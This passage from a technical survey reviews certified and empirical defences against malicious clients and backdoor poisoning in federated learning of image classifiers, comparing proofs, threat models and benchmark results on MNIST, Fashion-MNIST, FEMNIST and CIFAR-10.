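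Accuracy also falls, because dividing the clients among more groups leaves less data for each model. Nakada and colleagues measured this trade-off with 100 clients, each holding 500 training images from only two classes. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The table gives the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the number of malicious clients. A system that certified every test image against up to four malicious clients and none against five would score 450.

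| Groups | Average clients per group | FLCert's score on MNIST | FLCert's score on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 47 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 221 | 167 |
| 10 | 10 | 335 | 255 |
| 20 | 5 | 413 | 301 |
| 50 | 2 | 245 | 207 |
| 100 | 1 | 19 | 18 |

With one group there is a single vote, and the certificate assumes that any malicious client can control it. Certified accuracy therefore falls to about zero as soon as one client is malicious. It would do so even if the server used the median or FLTrust, so a certified accuracy of zero does not show that an attack would succeed. However, when Nakada and colleagues ran a backdoor attack with boosted updates on the single model, which was trained by averaging, one to three malicious clients were enough for an attack success rate of nearly 100%.

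At the other extreme, each of the 100 models has learned only two classes and can't recognise the other eight. Random assignment causes a milder form of this problem even with 20 groups. Only 20 of the 100 clients hold any given class, so about a third of the groups have no examples of it, and their models are likely to vote wrongly on it. With 50 images per client, FLCert's certified accuracy on MNIST stayed above 80% only with two or fewer malicious clients. It also varied with the random assignment, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points at four malicious clients.

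CARVY-FL replaces the random assignment with groups that each combine different types of clients. To identify the types, every client first trains for one pass over its data, and the server sorts the clients by the similarity of their updates. In the same test, certified accuracy stayed above 80% up to five malicious clients and above 60% up to nine. Nine is close to the maximum, because changing more than ten of the 20 models' votes can overturn even a unanimous result.

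The change weakens the proof, though. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could influence its assigned type by manipulating its first update. The vote-counting argument depends on the groups being fixed. If a false update moves honest clients into different groups, more than $m$ votes may change. The certified figures for CARVY-FL are therefore guaranteed only against malicious clients that behave honestly until the server has formed the groups.

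Another experiment used a backdoor attack with the malicious clients spread over as many groups as possible. With eight malicious clients, CARVY-FL reduced the attack success rate on MNIST by about 50% compared with FLCert. With ten or eleven, it sometimes did worse than FLCert, because the attackers then had a client in at least half of its 20 groups. FLCert's random assignment placed ten malicious clients in 8.7 groups on average.

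### One model with clipping and noise

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a certificate that requires training only one model. In each round, the server combines the updates as usual, then clips the model rather than the updates to a maximum length $\rho$. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter and sends the result to the clients. After the last round, it clips the model again, makes 1,000 noisy copies and takes a vote over their predictions.

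The proof compares a training run that contains a backdoor with the same run without it. Because of the noise, each run produces a range of possible models rather than a single one. If the two ranges overlap enough, a label that wins clearly in one also wins in the other. For a backdoor added in round $t_0$ of $T$, the label does not change as long as the change to each poisoned example has a length below

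$$\mathrm{RAD}=\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\right)\sigma^2}{2RL^2\,\sum_i a_i^2\,\prod_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\left(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1\right)}}$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy votes for the leading label, and $p_B$ is an upper bound for the runner-up. $R$ is the number of malicious clients, and $L$ limits how much the gradient changes when a training example changes. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The strength of malicious client $i$ is measured by $a_i$, the product of its weight in the average, its boost factor, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the share of its data that it has poisoned.

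The product over later rounds reflects the benefit of continued honest training. At $\rho=\sigma$, each round multiplies the bound on the difference between the two runs by 0.68, so ten rounds reduce it to about 2%. But noise that strong would destroy the model. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, so the noise vector would be about 89 times as long as the parameter vector. When $\rho$ is many times $\sigma$, the factor is almost exactly 1 and later rounds barely reduce the bound. In experiments, training for longer did not raise the largest radius that Xie and colleagues could certify, which they attribute to the numerical difficulty of computing $\Phi$.

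FLCert objects that CRFL's guarantee covers only one form of attack. CRFL's theorem supports this objection, since it assumes that the malicious clients add a backdoor to their data, train in the prescribed way, boost their updates and all attack together in a single round. A client that sends an arbitrary vector is outside this threat model. Doubling the boost factor also halves the certified radius, so a server relying on the certificate would have to assume a limit on the boost factor, which the attacker chooses.

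Xie and colleagues claim a different kind of generality for their certificate, which can apply to changes to features, individual training examples or whole clients. They say the 2021 voting method certifies only at the level of clients and requires hundreds of models. They also suggest that their proof could extend to attacks repeated at regular intervals.

The theorem also covers only convex, smooth losses, and the experiments used logistic regression on MNIST, EMNIST (a larger set of handwritten characters) and loan data. Xie and colleagues call the efficient calculation of $L$ for neural networks an open question. Even for logistic regression, they derived $L$ by comparing examples with the same label, so it accounts for the pattern that a backdoor adds to an image but not for the false label that usually goes with it.

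*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) found that CRFL could stop a newer backdoor attack called F3BA if the noise was strong enough for the certified radius to cover the trigger, but noise that strong caused a very large loss of accuracy.

CRFL's "certified accuracy" also differs from FLCert's, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. CRFL's version is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. It falls as the backdoor pattern grows, whereas FLCert's falls as the number of malicious clients grows.

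### Certificates from differential privacy

Some federated systems already add noise for another reason, to stop anyone from inferring a client's data from the trained model. Differential privacy is the standard definition of success. A training method is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for clients if, for any two sets of clients that differ by one member and any set of possible models, the probability $P$ of ending in that set under one and the probability $P'$ under the other satisfy

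$$P \le e^{\varepsilon}P' + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. The server provides this privacy by clipping all updates to a fixed length and adding Gaussian noise to their sum.

A method whose result barely depends on any one client also limits what a malicious client can do. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this observation into a certificate. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the model's expected confidence in the leading label and the runner-up, averaged over the randomness of training. One malicious client can reduce $F_A$ by at most a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon}$ and raise $F_B$ by at most the same factor, leaving $\delta$ aside. As with votes, the attacker gains twice, so the leading label is safe if $F_A$ is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times $F_B$.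 With $\delta$ included, the prediction is safe against any number of malicious clients below

$$K=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

Suppose $F_A$ is 0.8, $F_B$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, $K$ is 10.4 and the certificate covers ten malicious clients. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ it covers two, and at $\varepsilon=1$ only one. At $\varepsilon=5$, the expected confidence in the leading label would have to be about 22,000 times that in the runner-up to cover even one client.

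These figures hold the confidences fixed, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which makes the model less confident. Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy increased the number of malicious clients they could certify against, while very strong privacy reduced it, as did more heterogeneous data.

Like FLCert's certificate, this one covers any attack by a limited number of clients, provided the server honestly clips updates and adds noise. It also applies to neural networks, because the proof uses only the privacy guarantee. However, the certified prediction is the one that scores highest on average over many possible training runs. Any single trained model may predict something else, and estimating the average requires training many models, as FLCert does.

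Xie and colleagues also proved a guarantee that directly addresses backdoors. They measure an attack by the model's loss on inputs that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, so a lower loss means a more successful attack. If the expected loss after honest training is $J$, then $k$ malicious clients cannot reduce it below about $e^{-k\varepsilon}J$, again leaving $\delta$ aside. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and two malicious clients, at least 37% of the original loss remains. For a given $J$, this lower bound always rises with stronger privacy, because it does not require the model to be accurate. Heavy noise keeps the model from learning much about either the digits or the backdoor.

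### New backdoor certificates for central training

Two papers from 2026 certify predictions when an attacker changes both the training data and the test input, as in a backdoor attack with a trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise both during training and to the test input, and derives a single guarantee for the combination. Its experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, let the user set separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, the size of the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the test input.

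Both threat models describe changes to a single training set, so their guarantees do not carry over directly to federated learning. A limit of 100 corrupted examples does not constrain a malicious client, which can send an update that no set of training examples would produce. An extension looks possible, because the theorem in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* applies to any randomised training method whose privacy is known for the change in question. A federated version would need a method whose privacy is known for the replacement of whole clients, and the resulting bounds might be much weaker.

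### Certified accuracy is still a measurement

FLCert's proof applies to a given input and a given set of votes. The 81% figure comes from counting the MNIST test images with a wide enough vote gap after simulated training. Nakada and colleagues compute certified accuracy by training with honest clients only and counting the votes on a test set. They note that the result is a lower bound on accuracy in deployment only if the deployment data come from the same distribution as the test set.

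MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the uncertainty from sampling is below one percentage point. The greater uncertainty is whether the test images and simulated clients resemble those in a real deployment. A hospital that adopted FLCert could calculate a valid certificate for each new scan, because the vote-counting rule would be the same. But it could not assume it would certify 81% of them, because the vote gaps would depend on its scans and on how patients were distributed among the participating hospitals.

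Even on MNIST, the share of test images that FLCert certifies depends heavily on the set-up. With 1,000 clients, it certified 81% of images against attacks by 10% of clients. When Nakada and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 50 images covering two digits and used 20 groups, it certified at most 20% against the same share of malicious clients. Both experiments used the same theorem and test images, but they differed in the number of clients, the groups and the division of the training data.

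## Why most defences are tested and not proved

Convergence theorems and FLCert's certificate show that proofs about malicious clients are possible, even for neural networks. Yet the main evidence for most new defences still comes from simulated attacks. Many papers proposing defences also contain a theorem, but it often covers only one component of the defence or one kind of attack, leaving the rest to experiments.

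### Premises about data that the server cannot inspect

Convergence theorems assume a limit on how much honest clients differ. An operator cannot check this limit and has to assume it holds, because the server receives only the updates, some of which may come from malicious clients. If the updates from ten hospitals vary widely, the cause may be an attack or just different patients. Researchers can measure the variation among honest clients in a simulation because they know which clients are honest.

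FLTrust's trusted dataset only partly solves this problem, because FLTrust's theorem requires the clients' data and the server's own examples to come from the same distribution. Cao and colleagues mention that Google has employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. The server can inspect what the employees type, but it cannot check that the public types the same way.

Experiments in Virat Shejwalkar's *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023) show how much this premise can matter. The work presents Divide-and-Conquer, a defence with a theoretical guarantee. With 20% of clients malicious, it withstood all the existing attacks on IID data. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, it failed against attackers who knew the honest clients' gradients but stopped those who did not.

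### Neural networks

The strongest convergence theorems require a bowl-shaped loss. Even if a neural network had one, FLTrust's bound on the error left after training would be loose for a large model, because it is proportional to a term that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of trusted examples. The digit network described earlier has about 212 times as many parameters as logistic regression on MNIST, so the server would need about 21,000 trusted examples instead of 100 to keep this term the same.

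The theorem also needs a minimum learning rate, which its premises omit. Without that minimum, the printed bound implies that the model approaches the best one at a fixed rate even if the learning rate is so small that the model hardly moves.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, faced the same difficulty with backdoors. Their server discards updates that point in a different direction from the majority, clips the rest to the median length $S$ and adds Gaussian noise to the combined model. Their theorem uses differential privacy to set the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter:

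$$\sigma = \frac{S}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The reasoning is that a model cannot contain a backdoor if poisoned examples have almost no effect on it. Nguyen and colleagues proved the result for linear models and relied on experiments for deep networks. They describe proving it for deep networks as an open problem, even when all the data are in one place.

Such a proof might not help much. In the formula, setting $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$ makes $\sigma$ about 4.8 times $S$. For the digit network, the noise vector would then be about 6,000 times as long as the longest clipped update, which would destroy the model. A server can add far less noise, but $\varepsilon$ then becomes so large that the privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing. The evidence that FLAME works well on neural networks therefore comes from the tests.

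Neural networks are an obstacle mainly to proofs that follow the parameters through training, which FLCert's vote count does not do.

### Clustering, history and thresholds

Many defences separate honest from malicious clients in several steps, and a theorem about one step may not extend to the next. FLDetector predicts each client's updates and averages the differences between the predicted and actual updates over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. A clustering algorithm then uses the scores to split the clients into two groups. Zhang and colleagues proved that honest clients have a lower expected score than malicious ones if the malicious clients reverse the sign of their true updates in every round. The theorem also assumes IID data, smooth losses, a small learning rate and plain averaging. It does not guarantee that the scores differ enough for the clustering to separate honest from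 malicious clients.

Nor could the theorem extend to every attack. FLDetector relies on the relation

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $g_i^t$ is client $i$'s gradient in round $t$ and $H_i^t$ is the average curvature of its loss between the last two models. A malicious client that computes true gradients on mislabelled data satisfies this relation too, so its updates can be as predictable as an honest client's.

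In tests, FLDetector did much more than the theorem guarantees. On CIFAR-10, with 28 of 100 clients malicious and the median as the aggregation rule, it reduced the success rate of the *A Little Is Enough* backdoor from 95.2% to 1.8%. It also withstood an adaptive attack in which malicious clients kept their updates close to the server's predictions.

Other researchers got worse results. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients accurately, and attributed the weakness of such defences to heterogeneous data. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives two specific causes. FLDetector uses one curvature estimate for all clients, which works best when clients are similar, and a client that has just turned malicious still has a good history. Both papers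 propose rival methods, which gave the researchers a reason to look for faults, but FLDetector's theorem also doesn't cover heterogeneous data.

Threshold rules are easier to analyse, though the result may not be the one an operator needs. The defence in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) gives each client a suspicion score and removes those more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of removing an honest client is at most

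$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

which is about 0.15% for $\lambda=3$. This protects honest clients from false accusations, but it puts no limit on how often a malicious client escapes. In fact, if the server calculates the mean and standard deviation from the scores of only ten clients, no score can be more than three standard deviations above the mean. A threshold of $\lambda=3$ would then never remove anyone.

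Recent defences have become more elaborate. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces each update to the two directions in which the updates vary most and clusters the results. It then trains a generator to produce artificial updates at the edge of the honest cluster, and clusters everything again so that unusual honest clients can rejoin. The server must already know that at least two clients are honest. *EnCAgg* also assumes that attackers do not know the aggregation rule, which excludes adaptive attacks from the threat model.

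*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores each client on how far its update departs from a reference model and how fairly its model treats different groups, such as men and women. The server trains the reference model on a little clean data plus synthetic examples. Both papers list a method and experiments as their contributions, but no theorem.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a general theory. It classifies backdoor attacks by $\delta$, here the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Outlier removal and robust aggregation work best when $\delta$ is large, while fine-tuning the model on a small clean dataset works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weak backdoor is easier to erase. An attacker facing both kinds of defence can succeed only at distances in between, and Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that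 a good combination can leave no distance at which an attack succeeds.

Their supporting propositions are informal arguments, for example that distant updates are more likely to look like outliers. A single distance also doesn't capture an update's effect, since two updates equally far from the honest average can have very different effects. Even so, in tests with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious, their three best combinations withstood every attack tried.

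The table compares these defences with CARVY-FL, the voting method from the previous section, whose proof covers individual predictions.

| Defence | Result proved | Main premises of the proof | Supported only by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust (2020) | The model ends within a bounded distance of the best one | Bowl-shaped loss, one local step, all data from one distribution | Neural networks, resistance to backdoors |
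| FLAME (2021) | A level of noise that removes backdoors | Linear model, with the clipping length standing in for its sensitivity to poisoned data | Deep networks |
| FLDetector (2022) | Honest clients have lower expected suspicion scores | IID data, smooth losses, plain averaging, attackers that reverse their updates | Correct detection, backdoors, adaptive attacks |
| Hammer and Anvil (2025) | Informal propositions and a conjecture | Malicious minority, small clean dataset | Resistance to backdoors |
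| GuardFed (2025) | None among its stated contributions | – | Accuracy and fairness under attack |
| EnCAgg (2026) | None among its stated contributions | – | Accuracy under attacks that vary between rounds |
| CARVY-FL (2026) | Up to $m$ malicious clients cannot change a certified label | Malicious clients behave honestly until the server has formed the groups | Share of inputs certified, results when attackers exceed the certified number |

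### How strong an attacker to assume

Proofs usually assume that malicious clients know everything and can send anything. Fenaux and colleagues defend this practice by comparing it with cryptography, where a scheme that withstands the strongest attacker also withstands weaker ones. Their attacker sees every honest update before choosing its own, and it broke 13 existing defences. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, warn that defences without a guarantee for individual predictions may fail against more advanced attacks. They count FLTrust among these defences because its theorem bounds only the model's parameters.

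Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this literature no longer reflects real deployments. Two of the four authors work at Google, which runs Gboard. They point out that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of the clients of an app with a billion installations. They also consider poisoned updates an unlikely threat in cross-silo training, where the clients are under contract and professionals maintain the software.

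Experiments have tested untargeted poisoning with much smaller numbers of attackers. With plain averaging on FEMNIST, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 73.4% when just 0.01% sent poisoned updates. The second loss is substantial, and causing it in a system of a billion phones would require 100,000 of them. Robust aggregation rules did better, losing less than 1% of accuracy in most settings even with 1% of clients malicious. Norm clipping protected the model as well as more sophisticated rules.

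The FLCert paper notes that an attacker can simulate many fake phones on one powerful computer, so an attack may be easier than the comparison with 250 million phones suggests. The claim that clipping is sufficient rests on experiments, and Shejwalkar and colleagues list the theoretical basis of norm clipping as "Not established".

The two sides also studied different problems, so both sets of results can be right. Fenaux and colleagues tested backdoors with 20 clients, where one attacker makes up 5% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested untargeted poisoning and drew their main conclusions about systems with thousands to billions of clients.

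Assuming a realistic number of attackers would also make some proofs more useful. The bound by Allouah and colleagues rules out any guarantee at $B^2=3$ when 20% of clients are malicious. It is far milder at 1%, because the factor that multiplies $G^2/(8\mu)$ is only about 0.01. The bound is pessimistic largely because of the assumed number of attackers, which an operator can reconsider without assuming that the attackers are ignorant or weak.

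Certified defences can lower accuracy as well as add computation. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and heterogeneous data, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 86.6% accuracy for plain averaging, 74.2% for a voting ensemble and 64.1% for CRFL. An operator who considers attacks unlikely may refuse to give up 12 percentage points of accuracy for protection against them. Defences with proofs do not always lose this much accuracy, since the trimmed mean has a convergence theorem and also reached 86.6%. Krum reached only 46.9% and does not provide a certificate.

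### Updates that the server cannot see

Some systems hide individual updates even from the server, because an update can reveal the client's private data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which researchers reconstructed such data from clients' gradients. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each message then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the messages.

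The sum of the clients' updates is enough for averaging but not for most defences. If three clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the sum is 3.0 and the median is 1.0. If they send −10, 6 and 7, the sum is the same but the median is 6. Krum, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, FLDetector and FLAME's filter also need the individual updates. Because secure aggregation reveals only the sum, it also stops an operator from measuring how much the updates differ, which makes the premises of convergence theorems still harder to check.

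In principle, the clients and server could compute any of these rules on encrypted data. Nguyen and colleagues designed a version of FLAME that does this, but Lycklama and colleagues consider general methods too inefficient to be practical for existing robust rules with a single server. Using several servers that do not collude would be more efficient, though an operator may struggle to find organisations that everyone trusts to stay independent. FLCert avoids the problem if each group uses plain averaging, because the server then needs only one sum per group. However, clients in small groups have less privacy, and a client alone in its group has none.

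### Proving that a hidden update is small

Norm clipping is simple enough to enforce without revealing the updates. In RoFL, each client sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its update without disclosing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed update has norm at most $B$. The server can verify the proof without learning anything else about the update. Commitments can be added together like the updates themselves, so they work with secure aggregation.

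The cryptography guarantees, under standard assumptions, that a malicious client cannot get an update longer than $B$ accepted. With 30 equally weighted clients, each can therefore contribute a vector of length at most $B/30$ to the average in a round. But no theorem establishes how small $B$ must be to keep a backdoor out of a neural network, so Lycklama and colleagues had to find out by experiment.

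Their digit experiment followed Sun and colleagues', and they also used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 40 per round. Limits of 4.0 for the digits and 5.0 for CIFAR-10 stopped a boosted single-round attack, even when the attacker adapted its method to the limit. When the attacker had a client in every round, limits of 1.0 and 5.0 prevented the backdoor with hardly any loss of ordinary accuracy.

Sun and colleagues found that a limit of 3 was enough to defend the digits task against an older attack. RoFL's cryptographic proof holds equally for limits of 1 and 3, so an operator cannot use it to choose between them.

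The limits were much less effective against backdoors that target rare inputs. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to classify European-style 7s as 1s, and in another, to classify images of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, as trucks. Few or no honest clients have such images, so honest clients' updates do little to correct the false label. Lycklama and colleagues connect this weakness to the need for models to memorise rare examples, because a model that can learn an unusual case from one honest client can also learn one from an attacker.

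EIFFeL and ACORN also check hidden updates. As with RoFL, a valid proof shows that an update follows the chosen rule, but experiments are still needed to show whether that makes the update harmless.

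## What MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 can and cannot show

The evidence for most defences comes from experiments, so their credibility depends partly on the data used. Researchers usually take a public dataset, divide it among simulated clients and let some of them attack. Of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed, 45 used at least one of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are all sets of small labelled images.

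### Three small image datasets

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of images, image size and number of classes, but shows clothing sold by the online retailer Zalando. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017), the paper that introduced the dataset, presents it as a direct replacement for MNIST. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels square, with 50,000 for training. Each image consists of 784 numbers in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 3,072 in CIFAR-10. In all three datasets, the ten classes are equal or nearly equal in size, so a model that guesses at random is right about 10% of the time.

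The datasets differ in difficulty. The best centrally trained models exceed 99.7% accuracy on MNIST. For federated training without attackers, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reports 98.7% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the same group's accuracies on Fashion-MNIST range from about 75% to 89%, depending on the set-up. Other CIFAR-10 results range from 59.6% (Baruch and colleagues) to 86.6% (Shejwalkar and colleagues). The difficulty of a test therefore depends on the network and the training method as well as the dataset.

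These datasets became standard partly because training on them takes little compute, which matters when every combination of attack and defence needs its own training run. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, implements 14 attacks and 17 defences, so trying each pair once on a single dataset takes 238 runs. The datasets are also familiar, and the common machine-learning libraries can load MNIST with a line or two of code.

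A third attraction is that researchers can compare a new result with older ones on the same images, but the experiments may have little else in common. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that most studies test attacks and defences in isolation, often with inconsistent settings. Dao and colleagues list differences in the number of attackers, the timing of attacks, the heterogeneity of the data and the version of FedAvg.

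None of the three datasets comes divided among real clients. Fashion-MNIST's pictures, for example, all come from one company, so there are no separate owners whose data could differ. Researchers have to split the data among simulated clients by some rule. That rule largely determines how much honest clients' updates vary, and this variation limits what every convergence theorem can guarantee.

### How often defence papers use them

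The abstract of the 2025 survey states that around 30% of the 50 papers use only MNIST. The body of the survey is vaguer, with MNIST "constituting 30% of the works". In their 2023 paper, which reviewed the same 50 works, Khan and colleagues wrote that 30% base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone. The survey also includes a table of the datasets in each paper, which gives these counts:

| Datasets in the paper | Papers out of 50 |
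|---|---|
| MNIST, alone or with others | 35 |
| CIFAR-10, alone or with others | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, alone or with others | 17 |
| FEMNIST, alone or with others | 13 |
| MNIST and nothing else | 7 |
| Nothing beyond MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 18 |
| At least one text, tabular or sensor dataset | 19 |

Only 14% of the papers use MNIST alone. The 30% figure makes sense as a judgement of how heavily papers rely on MNIST, because Khan and colleagues also meant papers such as FLTrust, which used several datasets but in their view drew significant conclusions from MNIST. The table also contradicts the survey's remark that the field relies exclusively on images, since 19 papers include another kind of data. The broader criticism still holds, because more than a third of the papers use only the three standard datasets.

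The survey covers work up to 2023, and two later papers show that practice varies. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), a study of attacks, describes MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST as widely used and uses them in its main experiments. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests a defence on FEMNIST, a synthetic dataset and a collection of tweets, and does not use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10.

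### The trimmed mean and FLDetector on different datasets

Khan and colleagues (2023) tested the trimmed mean with FedAvg when 20% of clients were malicious. The attackers used an untargeted attack designed for the trimmed mean. This attack pushes each parameter in the opposite direction from honest clients. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10.

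The group's summaries of this experiment are misleading in two places. They describe the fall in accuracy on MNIST as less than 1%, but the accuracies they give differ by two percentage points. The 2025 survey describes declines "peaking at 50% for CIFAR10", but 50% appears to be the remaining accuracy. Accuracy fell by 32 percentage points, or 39% of its original value.

The datasets look more alike when compared by the relative increase in errors. The error rate rose from 1.3% to 3.3% on MNIST, a factor of 2.5, compared with factors of 1.9 on FEMNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10. Part of MNIST's apparent robustness therefore comes from its low starting error rate, since a model that makes very few errors can make more than twice as many and still look accurate. For most users, the loss of accuracy in percentage points matters more, because 32 extra errors in every 100 inputs would make a product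 unusable, while two might go unnoticed.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the trimmed mean is highly robust on MNIST but not on the other datasets. But every run in this comparison used the trimmed mean, so it is unclear how much accuracy it saved compared with plain averaging under the same attack. The model and the number of clients also varied between datasets, as well as the difficulty. The group used a small convolutional network for MNIST and FEMNIST and a deeper one for CIFAR-10, with 300 clients for FEMNIST and 100 for the others. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, the same attack lowered accuracy by 5 to 27 points, depending on how the group divided the images among the clients.

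The contrast was even sharper for FLDetector, which Khan and colleagues tested on slightly harder tasks, made by adding small perturbations to the images or labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it flagged every malicious client and no honest ones, but on FEMNIST it flagged no clients at all. The results were the same with FedSGD and FedAvg. Khan and colleagues relied on the original FLDetector paper's results for unperturbed data, so their test establishes a failure only on perturbed FEMNIST.

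Dao and colleagues tested FLDetector on CIFAR-10 against five backdoor attacks. It caught 20% of the malicious updates, and only 40% of the updates it flagged were malicious. Both percentages were the same for all five attacks, which suggests that what the attackers did had little effect on which updates FLDetector flagged. FLDetector's creators had reported near-complete success against a backdoor on the same dataset. One likely reason for the difference is that Dao and colleagues selected only 10 of 100 clients in each round, which leaves FLDetector with gaps in its history of each client.

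### Why attacks do less damage on easy data

On an easy task, honest clients soon send similar updates. A malicious update must then either stand out or stay so close to the honest ones that it does little harm. Khan and colleagues explain FLDetector's results this way. The honest updates were tightly clustered on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the malicious ones were easy to separate. On FEMNIST, the honest updates were farther apart, and malicious ones could go undetected among them.

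Small damage to the model also changes fewer predictions on an easy task. A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. Suppose the correct class scores 9 and the runner-up 2 for an image of a digit, but 3.2 and 2.9 for a photograph. An attack that can shift each score by up to 1 can change the prediction for the photograph but not for the digit. This fits the finding by Baruch and colleagues that the same relative shift in parameters did much less damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

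Defences such as the median, Krum and FLDetector work by comparing updates, so robustness that comes from close agreement between honest updates counts partly in their favour. Wide gaps between scores protect any accurate model, including one trained with plain averaging, so the robustness they provide should not be credited to the defence.

Simple images can also restrict the attacker directly. The backdoor attack A3FL adjusts its trigger pattern to suit the model. Against plain averaging, it succeeded on 96.9% of triggered images in CIFAR-10 but on 60.1% in FEMNIST. Dao and colleagues attribute the difference to FEMNIST's small greyscale images, which leave less room to craft a trigger. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images are also small and greyscale, so they have the same limitation. This limitation doesn't stop every such attack, since another, IBA, reached 97.6% on FEMNIST.

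A defence can fail because the images are hard to classify or because the clients' data differ. FEMNIST has 62 classes instead of ten, and its clients are real writers, so FLDetector's failure on it could be due to either. Repeating the test with FEMNIST's images shuffled at random among the clients would help to separate the two causes. Even training on MNIST becomes hard to defend if clients differ enough, as in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues in which each client had images of only one digit.

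### What success and failure on easy data are worth

*Fashion-MNIST* repeats a saying among machine-learning researchers that "if it doesn't work on MNIST, it won't work at all", but that a method that does work on MNIST may still fail elsewhere. Likewise, a defence's failure on MNIST is stronger evidence than its success, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be.

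Suppose 95% of sound defences would pass an MNIST test, but so would 80% of useless ones, because the attack does little damage anyway. Someone who is 50% confident that a new defence is sound should become 54% confident if it passes and 20% confident if it fails. If 80% of sound defences and 20% of useless ones would pass a CIFAR-10 test, a pass on that test alone would raise confidence from 50% to 80%.

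Krum's collapse on MNIST under the adaptive attack by Cao and colleagues is informative because MNIST is an easy task. The task's difficulty can't explain the failure, and an operator has little reason to expect Krum to withstand a comparable attack on harder data.

If an attack fails even against plain averaging, a defence that did nothing would also pass the test, so a defence's success is informative only if we know how the attack performs without one. The table gives attack success rates from Dao and colleagues for four backdoor attacks with 10% of clients malicious, averaged over the last 30 of 300 rounds of attack.

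| Backdoor | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, trimmed mean | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger pattern | 58.2% | 82.6% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| Pattern split among the attackers | 37.8% | 42.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare inputs | 46.6% | 57.3% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 96.9% | 100.0% | 60.1% | 86.2% |

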